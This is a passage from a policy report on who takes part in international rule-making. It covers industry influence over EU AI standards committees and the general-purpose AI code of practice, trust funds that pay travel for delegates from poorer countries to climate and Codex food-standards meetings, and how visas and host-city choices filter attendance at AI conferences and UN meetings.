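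### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and found a few more in conference biographies and similar pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 worked for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society.

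Consultants may be overrepresented among people who mention JTC 21 online, because they sell their expertise and so have more reason than most to advertise a seat on the committee. The group saw no reason to suspect such bias. Its list was also incomplete, since the Commission counted more than 200 experts at the time. Still, the Commission agreed in January 2025 that industry was "the majority of participants", and defended this as a natural feature of highly technical work.

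A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire the inclusiveness task group had sent members in March 2025. It did not give a response rate, and the results are on the closed platform. People who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer.

The two counts may describe much the same membership. If consultants count as independents and not as industry, companies' share in Corporate Europe Observatory's figures is only 38%. The disagreement is then about whom the consultants work for, and they don't have to disclose their clients. Several insiders said that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where the companies have no office.

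Headcounts also don't reflect how voting works. National delegations vote on the drafts, and a multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch mirror committees, while civil society had 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

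Yet the largest companies have not always got their way. According to an expert on both committees, American technology firms pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt SC 42's management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited it. Despite the companies' greater numbers, the Commission used its power to refuse the text, ruling it unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, which costs a small non-profit another €40,000 and a large company almost nothing relative to its budget.

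Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw would take the most contested subjects away from these committees and have the Commission oversee the rules itself, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no such plans for now. The Ombudsman's inquiry followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory and ended on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration but urged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open, according to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

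### Developing countries in SC 42

In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers in SC 42, without dividing them by income. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, provides a rough guide to more recent participation. It lists 25 participating countries for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, with Peru as the only observer. Five of the 25 are middle-income (Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa) and none is low-income. SC 42 may attract more countries than JTC 1 does, since AI is a more popular subject than most of JTC 1's work.

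Leading roles were even scarcer. Of the 17 officers of SC 42 and its joint groups in November 2024, one came from China's national body and one from South Africa's. Nationality is an imperfect guide here too. The chair represents the United States, but Corporate Europe Observatory identifies him as a vice-president of Huawei's research arm.

A country can also hold a seat on a standards committee and hardly use it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* marks several names "No further response". These experts had said which standards they meant to work on, then stopped responding. India has many AI specialists, so the more likely explanation is that nobody was paying them to do the work.

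### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU chose a faster process that cost far less to join. In 2024 and 2025, academics and other independent experts chaired the drafting of a voluntary code of practice. Plenaries were online, so participants didn't have to pay air fares, and they didn't need to belong to a national body. The Commission received 430 submissions at the start, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part.

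In a plenary of 1,000 people, participants mostly listen. If they shared two hours equally, each would have about seven seconds to speak. Written comments therefore mattered more, but the deadlines were short. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft in November 2024. A non-profit with one half-time employee working on AI policy would have had five days of staff time to read the draft, consult its members and reply.

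Companies that make the models also had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, which other participants did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the process at least as friendly to industry as standard-setting, and expected these companies to do "the bulk of the work".

The Commission bases its case on the AI Act, which lets it invite providers and national authorities to help draw up the code and gives civil society, academics and others a supporting role. Two of the chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, also argued that providers are uniquely placed to address some of the risks. The chairs did need to ask the companies that will have to run a safety test whether it can be run, but that doesn't explain why the other participants couldn't listen to the answers.

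Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in January 2025, after only the first draft, so its remark about the bulk of the work was a forecast. Checking it would mean comparing each later draft with the comments made before it. This is possible for written comments that participants have published, but requests a company made aloud in a closed workshop are much harder to trace.

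## Does paying for travel give poorer countries more influence?

The UN climate negotiations have a trust fund that pays, for each summit, for two delegates from every country below an income threshold and three from each of the least developed countries and small island states. This is a form of *travel support*, meaning money from an organiser, government or foundation that pays a participant's fare, lodging or daily costs.

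A delegation of two or three people can cover only two or three of the many meetings that run at once. Chairs also call closed informal meetings at unpredictable times, and someone has to read hundreds of pages of proposals. In a large delegation, each major agenda item has its own negotiator or team. In a small one, a single person covers several items and falls behind as the talks get technical, according to Klöck and colleagues.

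Klöck and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 15 delegates, which is more than many negotiators from small states want. In a survey they cite, 41% of negotiators from small island states thought their country should send four or five people, and 34.5% thought six to ten. Klöck and colleagues reply that observers have seen delegations of around 17 struggle to keep up. The right number depends on what the delegation is for. Fifteen people can follow all the relevant meetings, go to some side events, talk to journalists and get some sleep. An island state that cares mainly about a few agenda items could probably manage with fewer, though still more than three. Klöck and colleagues estimate that the fund would have to at least quadruple its support to let poor countries participate fully, and they think this is very unlikely.

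The fund matters most to countries that would otherwise send nobody. Many could not attend without it, particularly the working sessions between summits.

### Larger delegations since Paris

From 2000 to 2009, the richer a country's income group, the larger its average delegation at the climate summits. Martinez, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations*, found that at the Paris summit in 2015, the two poorer income groups had the largest delegations on average for the first time. Excluding host countries, low-income countries' share of the 50 largest delegations rose from 8% in 2000–2014 to 22% in 2015–2018, while high-income countries' share fell from 54% to 30%. The average delegation from sub-Saharan Africa grew by around 320%, compared with 118% in other regions.

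Klöck and colleagues still found that richer countries tended to send more people to the summits from 2015 to 2023, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between income and delegation size. The two results are compatible because a few very large delegations can raise the average for a whole income group but barely affect a rank correlation, which gives every country equal weight. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, sent 298 people on average, and Côte d'Ivoire sent 282.

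Population predicted delegation size better than income did, with a correlation of 0.52. Some of the smallest delegations come from rich microstates such as San Marino and Liechtenstein, which a fund for poor countries can't help. Tuvalu, with 11,000 people, sent 26 delegates on average, so a tiny country can send a large team if it makes this a priority. The number of delegations with 15 people or fewer fell from around 70 at some summits in the late 2010s to 16 at the Dubai summit in 2023.

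The UN's trust fund can't have caused this growth, since it pays for three people at most. It isn't clear who paid for the rest, or how many of them negotiated. Martinez and colleagues point out that delegations from poorer countries began to grow at about the time that attendance by non-governmental organisations fell, after the 2009 Copenhagen summit. Some campaigners may have started to attend on government badges. Company representatives can do the same, and Martinez and colleagues warn that larger delegations from states with weak institutions could be easier for lobby groups to capture. If so, a delegation of 300 might represent an oil company's interests as well as its country's.

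There is no good measurement of whether the larger delegations won more. Martinez and colleagues call the growth a "natural experiment" that could separate the effect of delegation size from other causes, but they do not report a result. They do note that adaptation (measures to cope with a changing climate), which matters a great deal to poor countries, has received more attention at the talks. This could be a sign of influence, but it could equally be the reason more delegates came, as Martinez and colleagues suggest.

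The best statistical evidence is still Weiler's finding that delegation size barely mattered at Cancún in 2010 once he controlled for GDP. Martinez and colleagues misreport this result as its opposite. Someone could repeat Weiler's interviews and scoring for the years after Paris. The effects of size and wealth should be easier to separate than in 2010, because African delegations have grown much faster than African economies.

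### Twelve years of fares for food standards

Travel support has been tested more directly at the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body that sets food standards. Codex standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization has used them as its food safety benchmark since 1995, and it treats a country that bases its rules on them as meeting its requirements. A Codex limit on pesticide residues can therefore affect whether a farmer in Ghana can sell a crop abroad.

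Many developing countries stayed away from Codex because of the cost of its meetings, according to UN News' *$40 million UN trust fund to help poor countries food safety forum*. The two UN agencies behind Codex, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), launched a trust fund in 2003, aiming to spend $40 million over 12 years. According to FAO, the fund supported 2,359 participants at Codex meetings and over 1,100 in training courses and workshops between 2004 and 2015.

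These totals are large, but the fund had to divide them among many countries. By the end of 2009 it had already helped people from 129 countries. If divided equally among them, 2,359 participants over 12 years would come to about three trips per country every two years. In 2010, Codex had 16 active committees and task forces, besides the annual meeting of the full Commission.

In 2010 four consultants reviewed for FAO how developing countries took part in setting food and plant-health standards. Their report includes attendance rates, the share of each group's members that came to a given meeting.

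| Codex meetings | Industrialised members | Developing members |
|---|---|---|
| General committees, 2000–2003 | 60–70% | 17% |
| General committees, 2006–2008 | 60–70% | 25–27% |
| Meat and milk committees, 2000–2008 | 50–65% | under 15% |
| Separate working groups, 2008 | 30–45% | under 10% |

In the general committees, which deal with subjects such as food labelling and hygiene, the attendance rate of developing countries rose by about half after the fund started. The rate for industrialised countries did not change, so a general rise in interest in Codex probably does not explain the increase. Some rich host countries also helped by holding sessions in developing countries, and the United States paid for some delegates directly. The fund probably caused much of the increase, but this closed only about a fifth of the gap in attendance rates between the two groups.

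Developing countries were least represented in the working groups, which work on a text between committee sessions. A country that attends only the main session gets a draft that others have already shaped. The working-group figures cover only one year, so they can't show whether the fund made any difference there.

### What the delegates could do once they arrived

The fund had three aims: to widen attendance, to get more countries to develop and present national positions, and to get more of them to supply scientific data and advice. According to FAO's consultants, by the end of 2009 it had achieved the first, made some progress on the second and achieved little on the third.

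The third aim matters because Codex bases its standards on science. A government that wants a different limit for a pesticide needs measurements of residues in its own crops, and an air fare doesn't pay for the laboratories and trained staff this takes. Without such data, a delegate can object to a proposed limit but has little evidence to support the objection.

Many delegates also struggled with the working languages, received documents late or did not know how to gather support for a position. Some governments sent a different person to each meeting because officials expected to take turns, so each new delegate had to learn the procedure from scratch.

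Codex treats silence as acceptance and normally adopts a standard unless someone keeps objecting. A delegate who stays silent because they can't follow the debate therefore has the same effect on the decision as one who agrees. Higher attendance may make a standard look more widely supported than it is.

Codex also invites written comments on each draft, usually twice, which would be a much cheaper way to take part if the comments influenced decisions. Some countries complained to the consultants that committees ignored their comments when nobody was there to defend them. The consultants suspected that committees had considered and rejected some of these comments, and that the absent countries were merely disappointed. Comparing how committees treated similar comments from present and absent countries would show who is right. If the countries are right, paying for a delegate to attend also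 gives that country's written comments more influence.

Ghana is the most encouraging case. The fund had supported its delegates at several meetings, and in 2008 Ghana got the nutrition committee to start revising its guidelines on supplementary foods for older infants and young children. Changing the agenda is a form of influence, even before anyone has agreed on the new text. But Ghana also had a well-run national office for Codex, a special account with money from government and industry, and delegations often of three to five people, while most West African countries sent two, one at the fund's expense and one at their own. Ghana might have asked for the revision without the fund's help, and its success may owe as much to the people at home who prepared the proposal as to the fund.

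### When the fund stopped paying

The first Codex fund supported countries in the poorest group for seven years, those in the middle group for five and those in the richest group for three or four. Over that time, countries had to cover a growing share of the cost themselves. By the time of the consultants' report, 23 countries had "graduated", in the fund's terms, and 16 of these were in Latin America.

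Some of the Latin American countries then came to fewer meetings. Evidently, cost had been a barrier for them, and the fund had not brought enough benefit, or enough attention from their governments, for anyone at home to pay instead. Other countries found money. In Uruguay, a technology laboratory paid for the head of the national Codex office to attend the Commission, and the national meat institute paid for officials to attend specialist committees.

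This is useful evidence because the fund withdrew support under a fixed rule, whether or not a country was doing well at Codex. But the consultants describe the fall in attendance only in general terms. They also had no graduates from the poorest group to study yet, and such countries would probably find it harder than Uruguay to replace the money.

Uruguay's solution also changes who has an interest in the delegate's work. A meat institute will presumably pay for travel to the committees that matter to the meat trade. The food company Nestlé paid for Malian delegates to attend Codex sessions in 2008. Consumer groups are much less likely to fund delegates, since most have trouble paying for their own trips.

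### From fares to national offices

Evaluators examined the first fund between June 2014 and February 2015, and WHO (2015) said their results would inform what came next. FAO and WHO started a second fund in January 2016, which shifted the focus from widening participation to building national capacity and offered grants of up to three years.

The first fund's record explains the change. It had helped most with attendance and least with scientific input, and it did not pay for capacity-building at home apart from training in how Codex works. In many developing countries, the national Codex office had too few staff and too little equipment to circulate drafts, collect views and send comments on time. Unlike a fare to one meeting, a good office helps a country with every Codex committee, including those it can't afford to attend.

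The second fund ran 43 projects in 62 countries, according to FAO's *Codex Trust Fund*. FAO says these projects helped low- and middle-income countries participate more by proposing new work, presenting national positions and submitting data. If this is right, the second fund made progress where the first had largely failed. But FAO helped to run the fund, and its summary gives no figures for proposals or data submissions before and after the projects. The first fund's main result was easier to check because it could be measured by counting delegates.

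The second fund also reached fewer countries than planned. It aimed to support every eligible country at least once in 12 years, at a cost of $3.3 million a year. The 62 countries it supported are about half of the 116 that were eligible for the first fund in 2010, so it probably left many out.

Both funds depended on donors. Halfway through its planned life, the first had received $9.3 million, less than a quarter of its target. The second ran short of money in 2024 and cancelled that year's call for applications, as WHO told the national Codex offices in *suspension of 2024 call for application for CTF2 support*. In November 2025 the Codex executive committee acknowledged the fund's financial troubles and "consequent phase-out", according to FAO's *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*. The committee recommended asking Codex members to consider other ways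 to support the countries concerned. FAO now describes the fund in the past tense, about two years before its planned 12-year term was due to end.

The fund has no obvious replacement. The Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), a partnership that pays for food-safety projects in developing countries, does related work, but FAO told its members that the facility could not take the fund's place, according to STDF (2026).

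The closure exposes a weakness of the capacity approach. If a fund closes halfway through building up an office, the staff may leave and the work may be wasted, whereas a country that loses travel funding misses some meetings. An office will outlast the fund if the government has taken it into its own budget. Attendance lists and comments from the 62 countries over the next few years should show how many governments did this.

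### Fares combined with training

The Women in Cyber Fellowship pays for women diplomats to attend UN talks on cybersecurity in New York and trains them to negotiate there. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and other governments back it. Unlike most travel funds, it has a published measure of engagement. Women made 42% of the interventions in the talks in February 2020, 37% in 2021 and 54% in July 2025.

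The figures don't show that the fellowship caused the encouraging rise to 54%, though training and a rehearsed speech plausibly make a diplomat readier to ask for the floor. The figures come from the fellowship's sponsors, who have an interest in its success, and there is no comparison group. Women's share may also have grown in other UN security talks because foreign ministries have promoted more women. The pandemic moved much of the diplomacy online, so the dip in 2021 may reflect video calls more than training. The 42% may not be a true baseline either, because the fellowship began in early 2020 and its first fellows may already be included in that figure.

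A rise in women's share of statements also doesn't show that poorer countries have gained influence, because a government can give a woman the speech that a man would otherwise have read. If a country makes three statements at a session and a fellow delivers all of them, women's share goes up, but the country says what it would have said anyway. Women diplomats may still gain experience and standing, which is a good reason to run such a programme. Finding out whether their countries gain too would require counting how often each country spoke before and after it had a fellow, then looking for its proposals in the text.

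Such a comparison would not be hard to set up. If more diplomats apply than the programme can take, the organisers could choose by lot among equally qualified applicants, then use later speeches, which are mostly public, to compare the countries of those who got a place with the countries of those who did not.

For AI, the closest counterpart is the Women in AI Fellowship of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which ran in 2025 and 2026 for women diplomats working on AI and international security. UNIDIR does not appear to have published figures on how often its fellows speak in negotiations or get a text changed. The programme is new, and few talks on military AI have produced a text to change. UNIDIR could still start recording now how often each fellow's country speaks, before later cohorts make a baseline impossible.

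### Do the donors get something in return?

Whoever pays for a delegate may choose the delegate, and will tend to prefer someone agreeable. The Codex fund largely avoided this problem because a donor could not pay for one helpful official and leave out a troublesome one. Each country's Codex office named the people it wanted to send and listed the meetings it cared about most. FAO and WHO staff then decided which groups of countries the fund could afford to support, and every country within a group got support for the same number of meetings.

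The organisers still had some say. Applicants had to consult the local FAO and WHO representatives, and a country that did not report on its last trip could not get support the following year. These conditions favour well-organised governments. The fund for the International Plant Protection Convention, which sets rules against the spread of plant pests, went further and sometimes gave preference to people who had contributed at earlier meetings. This gets more participation for the money, but it disadvantages people who have never had a chance to speak.

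A fellowship or a foundation's travel grant usually gives the donor more control, because someone has to choose who receives it. Civil-society participants have no government to nominate them, so a scheme for them can't simply copy the Codex rules. Donors could instead set the total and let a separate panel choose the recipients, much as FAO's consultants advised for Codex if it ever accepted food-industry money.

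Even delegates whom the donor did not choose may go easy on it in the hope of another ticket. This could happen in plant protection, where the European Commission was paying €250,000 a year for developing countries to take part in setting plant-health standards that the EU negotiates with a single coordinated position. In 2009 the plant protection convention supported travel for more than 45 countries. Only five or six of them drew on the shared trust fund, and the rest apparently relied on the European money. A delegate from one of those countries who opposed the EU would have been opposing the funder of their own travel.

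There is no direct evidence that funded delegates held back. Latin American countries complained openly about the Codex fund's rules and asked for changes, which suggests that recipients don't always defer. But many of those countries had already lost the fund's support, so they had less to lose. Deference would also be hard to detect, because deferential delegates would mostly stay silent, and many delegates stay silent for other reasons. Votes would be better evidence, but Codex rarely holds them.

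The alternative to donors' money also matters. A rich government can use its own budget, but Mali's alternative was Nestlé, which has a much more direct stake in food standards than most of the governments that paid into the Codex fund. A fund pooled from many donors seems the safest available option, since no single donor can end a country's participation, though pooling did not protect the Codex fund when donors in general lost interest.

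The last objection, that delegates come to ask for aid and have little interest in the rules, has some merit. Poor countries often need outside money for adaptation, and if growing attention to adaptation drew larger delegations to the climate summits, some of them probably came partly for the funding. Countries applying to the Codex fund could ask for training and technical assistance as well as travel. Delegates also received a daily allowance, and the custom of taking turns suggests that some ministries saw a Codex trip as a perk.

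Governments that ask for aid are often also taking a position on the rules. A country that can't test its crops for residues has good reason to say that a new limit should come with help to build a laboratory, because otherwise the limit will shut its farmers out of the market. In their submissions to the UN's AI Dialogue, governments put capacity-building first, which was a substantive disagreement with the groups that put safety first. An organiser who treated such requests as a distraction would exclude one of the main points that poorer governments came to make.

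## How do visas and the choice of host city filter participants?

Travel funding doesn't help someone who can't get a visa. The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation in London, trains 12 new climate negotiators a year from the least developed countries. Their delegations nominate them, and IIED pays for their travel and helps them apply for visas. Even so, Germany has refused an average of two of them a year since 2022, according to Stewart and Bishop's *Paper walls* (2025). Those who are refused miss the June working sessions in Bonn, where governments refine draft texts before the annual climate summit.

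### Applying for a visa

Visa applicants spend weeks and a fair amount of money before a consulate makes a decision. *Visa Information 2026*, from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, describes the US procedure for attendees. They buy a registration, download an invitation letter, apply online and wait for an interview, which can take a "highly variable" amount of time. NeurIPS suggests bringing the letter, bookings for a return flight and lodging, evidence of enough money for the trip, and proof of a job or course to return to.

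When a consulate refuses a visa, the applicant loses much of what they have spent. *Schengen visa rejection rates 2025*, from the commercial comparison site HelloSafe, puts the average loss at €185 per refused application for a Schengen visa, the short-stay visa shared by a group of European countries that includes Germany and Switzerland. Some applicants lose far more. One negotiator sponsored by IIED spent about $3,000 travelling to another country to apply, because of conflict in her own. Germany refused her, and she waited in that country for over three weeks while officials considered her appeal, which failed. Germany planned to abolish this free appeal in July 2025, leaving applicants to reapply or go to court.

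Consular officers want to know whether the applicant will go home afterwards. Canada refused Marina Dubova, a Russian student with a poster to present in Montreal, partly because of her finances and her limited job prospects in Russia, according to Zimmer's *As Visa Difficulties Persist, Scientists Push for Change*. Canada also rejected the first application from Patrick Sikalinda, who co-founded an agricultural AI company in Zambia, because officials thought he would overstay, as Schwartz (2018) reported in *Researchers still waiting on visas*. He had a letter from Google saying he would stay about four days. This test favours people with a steady job and savings. A ministry official will usually pass it more easily than a student or a campaigner between grants, so visas also select among people from the same country.

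### What refusal rates leave out

In the 2025 fiscal year the United States refused visitor visas to 68% of Kenyan applicants, 64% of Ghanaians and 6% of the Swiss, according to the US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*. Not every African country has a high refusal rate, and the rate for South Africans was 12%. Rates can also change quickly. The rate for Bangladeshis rose from 46% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, according to the department's figures for the two fiscal years.

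Schengen consulates received 11.93 million applications in 2025, according to VisasNews' *More than 10 million Schengen visas issued in 2025*, and refused about 1.78 million, or 15%, by HelloSafe's count. Switzerland refused 12.5% of applications, according to AXA's *Schengen Visa Statistics*. Business Today (2026) reports that Switzerland refused 13.6% of applicants in India, while the United States refused 22% of Indian nationals. The countries below are among those with the highest refusal rates. Their Schengen rates come from Nairametrics (2025).

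| Applicants from | US visitor visas refused, 2025 | Schengen visas refused, 2024 | Under the US entry ban of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 61% | 55% | No |
| Senegal | 74% | 47% | Yes |
| Nigeria | 57% | 46% | Yes |
| Republic of the Congo | 65% | 43% | Yes |
| Mauritania | 68% | 33% | Yes |

The two sets of rates are only roughly comparable. The United States counts by nationality, while the European Commission's *Short-stay visas issued by Schengen countries* (2024) counts by the country where people applied. Both cover all applicants, including tourists and family visitors, so someone with a UN invitation may be more likely to get a visa than the average applicant from their country. American rates also mean little for countries whose citizens seldom need a visa. Canada's rate is 53%, about the same as Pakistan's, but hardly any Canadians have to apply.

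The State Department bases its rate on each application's status at the end of the fiscal year in September, so an application that officials first refused and then approved counts as an approval. A visa that arrives too late also counts, such as one issued in March to a researcher who needed it for a December conference.

Visa refusal figures leave out people who never apply. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, has never been to NeurIPS, partly because of the time an Iranian has to spend on an American visa application. "I don't think any of these conferences are worth doing that," he told The Transmitter (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*). *Empty Chairs at the Annual UN Women's Conference (CSW)* (2026), a blog post from the Dutch gender-equality network WO=MEN, reports conversations with several people who had decided against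 attending a UN women's meeting in New York in March 2026. Some people hesitated because of their public profile, since American authorities now ask travellers for all their social media accounts. That requirement is most likely to deter people who have criticised the host government.

These uncounted losses can exceed the counted ones. Suppose that 100 people with accepted papers need a visa and 30 of them don't apply. Consulates refuse 20 of the other 70 and approve 15 only after the conference ends. The official refusal rate is 29%, but 65 of the 100 miss the meeting.

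### Distance and hotel beds

Kaya and Schofield (2020), in *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?*, analysed national delegations at the climate summits from 1995 to 2015 and called distance a "robust deterrent" of larger delegations. A country's resources and its interest in cutting fossil fuel emissions also affected delegation size. They found only limited evidence that countries more vulnerable to climate change sent more people. The climate summit moves between continents, so different countries face the long journey each year. If a process only alternates between Geneva and New York, as the UN's AI Dialogue has so far, much the same countries face the long journey every time.

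That finding concerns the number of people a country sends, which can fall without any country dropping out. For the 2025 climate summit in Belém, in the Brazilian Amazon, hotel beds were scarce and prices soared, and there were reports that many developing countries might send fewer people or stay for only a few days. Yet 193 countries registered a delegation, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025). Only Afghanistan, Myanmar, San Marino and the United States did not, and the American absence was unrelated to hotels. Brazil had offered free cabins on cruise ships to delegations from low-income countries that could not otherwise come, which may have prevented some absences.

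It is harder to say whether the shortage made delegations smaller. They averaged 59 people, fewer than at the previous two summits but about the same as at the two before those. Only 42,618 of the 56,118 people who registered to attend in person came, but other recent summits also had at least 10,000 no-shows. Some of the smallest delegations came from Europe, with two people each from Latvia, Slovakia and Liechtenstein. Registrations also don't show how long anyone stayed, and a team that can afford only four nights will miss most of a two-week negotiation.

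Hosts of the annual summits usually give delegates free, fast-tracked visas, as Stewart and Bishop point out, while Germany has no special procedure for the Bonn sessions. A negotiator from a poor country may therefore have found it easier to enter Brazil for the Belém summit than Germany for the Bonn sessions, even though Belém, unlike Bonn, did not have enough beds.

### AI research conferences

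Conferences such as NeurIPS influence which problems AI researchers study and how they measure progress. Regulators and standards committees later use those measures, so a researcher who can't present work on, say, errors in African languages loses an early chance to influence the measures.

Two days before NeurIPS 2018 opened in Montreal, researchers from MIT and Oxford were still waiting for Canadian visas, though some had applied months earlier. A speaker from the chipmaker Nvidia gave up and asked a colleague to give her talk. A Canadian official told Schwartz that the government had received a complete list of participants, with dates of birth, only that Monday. The organisers replied that they had sent what they could in October and did not keep dates of birth, for participants' security. They also did not track how many participants had visa problems.

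Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher involved in the Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS, said that Canada had denied visas to around half of the attendees the year it was held in Montreal. The year before, in California, the United States had denied about three out of 60. Leaving the United States seems to have made visa denials much more common for this group, at a time when other technology conferences were moving to Canada. These figures come from tweets, and the two groups may have differed. Part of the explanation may be that an African graduate student already living in the United States needs no new visa to go to California but does need one for Montreal. Where such a student lives therefore matters as well as which passport they hold.

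Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian AI researcher, said in 2018 that another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), would go to Africa partly because of visas. The pandemic forced the meeting planned for Ethiopia online, and ICLR met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023. Comparing attendance by country before, during and after Kigali would directly test what a move achieves. The figures for 2024, when ICLR met in Vienna, matter as much as those for Kigali. If African researchers came to Kigali but were missing again in Vienna, the move helped them attend only one meeting.

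NeurIPS has since tried using several sites at once. In 2025 it added Mexico City to its main site in San Diego, and the 2026 conference runs in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris between 6 and 13 December. Someone who can't enter the United States can now try France or Australia. But all three 2026 host countries are rich, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Asia. Researchers who need visas may also gather in Paris while the people they hoped to meet are in Atlanta.

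Workshop authors face a timing problem at every American site. In *Visa Information 2025*, NeurIPS warned that those who waited for their paper to be accepted before applying for a visa would very probably not get a decision in time. They had to pay for registration and apply before they knew whether they would have anything to present. NeurIPS gave those who applied by 23 October longer to cancel, which reduces the risk for people who can afford to pay up front.

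### When the organiser's home country sets the terms

Moving a meeting abroad doesn't free it from the law of the organiser's own country. In March 2026, for example, the foundation that runs NeurIPS said in a handbook that it could not provide "services", including peer review, to people representing organisations under US sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a search tool that covers more restrictions than the foundation has to follow. The China Computer Federation urged researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference and helping it.

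Four days after publishing the handbook, the foundation apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and changed the link. The narrower restriction remains because the foundation is under US jurisdiction. An employee of a sanctioned company could have a valid Australian visa and still be unable to submit a paper to the Sydney conference.

The threat of a boycott probably sped up the correction, and researchers from a smaller country could not have made the same threat. Some critics wanted the foundation to leave US jurisdiction. Roudi suggested a smaller step, that the foundation say whether it had asked the US Treasury for an exemption. There is some precedent for such an exemption. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission before editing papers from embargoed countries.

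### Getting into UN headquarters

Under the Headquarters Agreement of 1947, the United States must not impede travel to the UN by government representatives, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with official consultative status, or people whom the UN invites on official business. It must also grant them any visas they need, free of charge and as promptly as possible. A UN committee hears complaints about how the United States meets these obligations, and visas come up repeatedly, according to the Cyprus Mission to the UN (2025). The committee can make recommendations to the Secretary-General but can't issue visas.

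Since 1 January 2026 the United States has restricted entry for nationals of 39 countries, 26 of them in Africa, and for anyone travelling on Palestinian Authority documents. *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, bars nationals of 19 countries from almost all travel to the United States and suspends several types of visa, including the ordinary visitor visa, for nationals of another 19. For nationals of Turkmenistan, it restricts only immigration. The order has no expiry date, though officials must review it every 180 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025).

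The order exempts the visas that diplomats and government delegates use. It also exempts the C-2 visa for travel to the UN's headquarters district, which can cover accredited NGOs and UN invitees. In principle, a Nigerian campaigner from an accredited organisation can therefore still go to New York. Someone with a second passport from an unlisted country can use that passport to travel, which favours people with family or money abroad.

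Visa restrictions kept several activists, particularly from the Global South, out of the UN women's meeting in March 2026, which more than 4,600 civil-society delegates attended, according to IPS's *CSW70* (2026). Dutch organisations told WO=MEN that many of their partners had not received visas. Neither source gives a count or specifies which visa people applied for. The visa type matters because better advice from the UN might have helped some of them if they applied for ordinary visitor visas, but it would not have been enough if consulates were refusing C-2 visas.

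Organisations adapted in ways that changed who spoke. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom sent a smaller group, drawn largely from members who already lived in the United States, according to its *#CSW70WithoutUs* (2026). Palestinian groups decided to join only online events. Some sessions showed video messages or left an empty chair on the stage. A member living in the United States can't answer questions about daily life in Burkina Faso from experience, even if she represents a colleague there faithfully.

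Despite these absences, the host government did not get the text it wanted. The United States cast the only vote against the meeting's conclusions, which commit governments to action on AI governance and other matters. The text might have been stronger if more activists had attended, but the vote doesn't show whether it would have been.

Government delegates have also had trouble getting visas, despite their exemption. In September 2026 the United States refused visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other senior officials for the second year running, so only the Palestinian mission in New York could attend the General Assembly (Al-Monitor, *UN chief 'deeply regrets' US visa refusal to Abbas for annual meeting*, 2026). Uganda is not among the 39 countries, yet visa refusals cut its delegation to five officials, from the usual 30 to 50 (Bociurkiw, *The Great UN Guest-List Purge*,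 2026). Colombians, by contrast, found visas easier to get after a president endorsed by Donald Trump took office.

The Colombian example comes from one unnamed source in a journalist's newsletter. If it is right, it matters a good deal for the values recorded at a meeting, because a host government that gives visas more readily to its friends is selecting participants by opinion, whereas air fares are the same for its friends and its critics.

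The second UN Dialogue on AI opens in New York on 3 May 2027. If the present US entry restrictions still apply then, a minister from Gabon, like the one who co-led a discussion in Geneva, can travel on an exempt visa. A Gabonese campaigner whose organisation lacks consultative status would need a UN invitation that American officials accept, or an exception in the US national interest. AILA's *DOS Delegation of Authority on National Interest Exceptions to Restrictions on Entry* (2026) shows that the State Department's head of consular affairs has been able to grant these exceptions since January 2026. Kenya is not on the list of restricted countries, but a Kenyan lawyer may still be refused an ordinary visitor visa, as two-thirds of Kenyan applicants were in 2025.

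The UN could improve these odds by formally inviting everyone it accepts for the Dialogue, since the Headquarters Agreement covers invitees. The odds also depend on timing. Accredited NGOs could register for the women's meeting from October but had until 23 January to complete their approvals, according to the United Nations' *CSW70 ECOSOC-Accredited NGO Registration Form* (2025). A group that finished on the last day had just over six weeks to get a visa.

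Official papers do not guarantee a visa, however. In 2017 a women's rights network reported that two of its delegates, from Bangladesh and Nepal, could not get US visas, although neither country was then under the US travel ban. Its representative said the network had never before been refused visas after presenting UN credentials, according to IPS's *Travel Restrictions Cast Shadow on UN Women's Meeting* (2017).

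### Has anyone tested the remedies?

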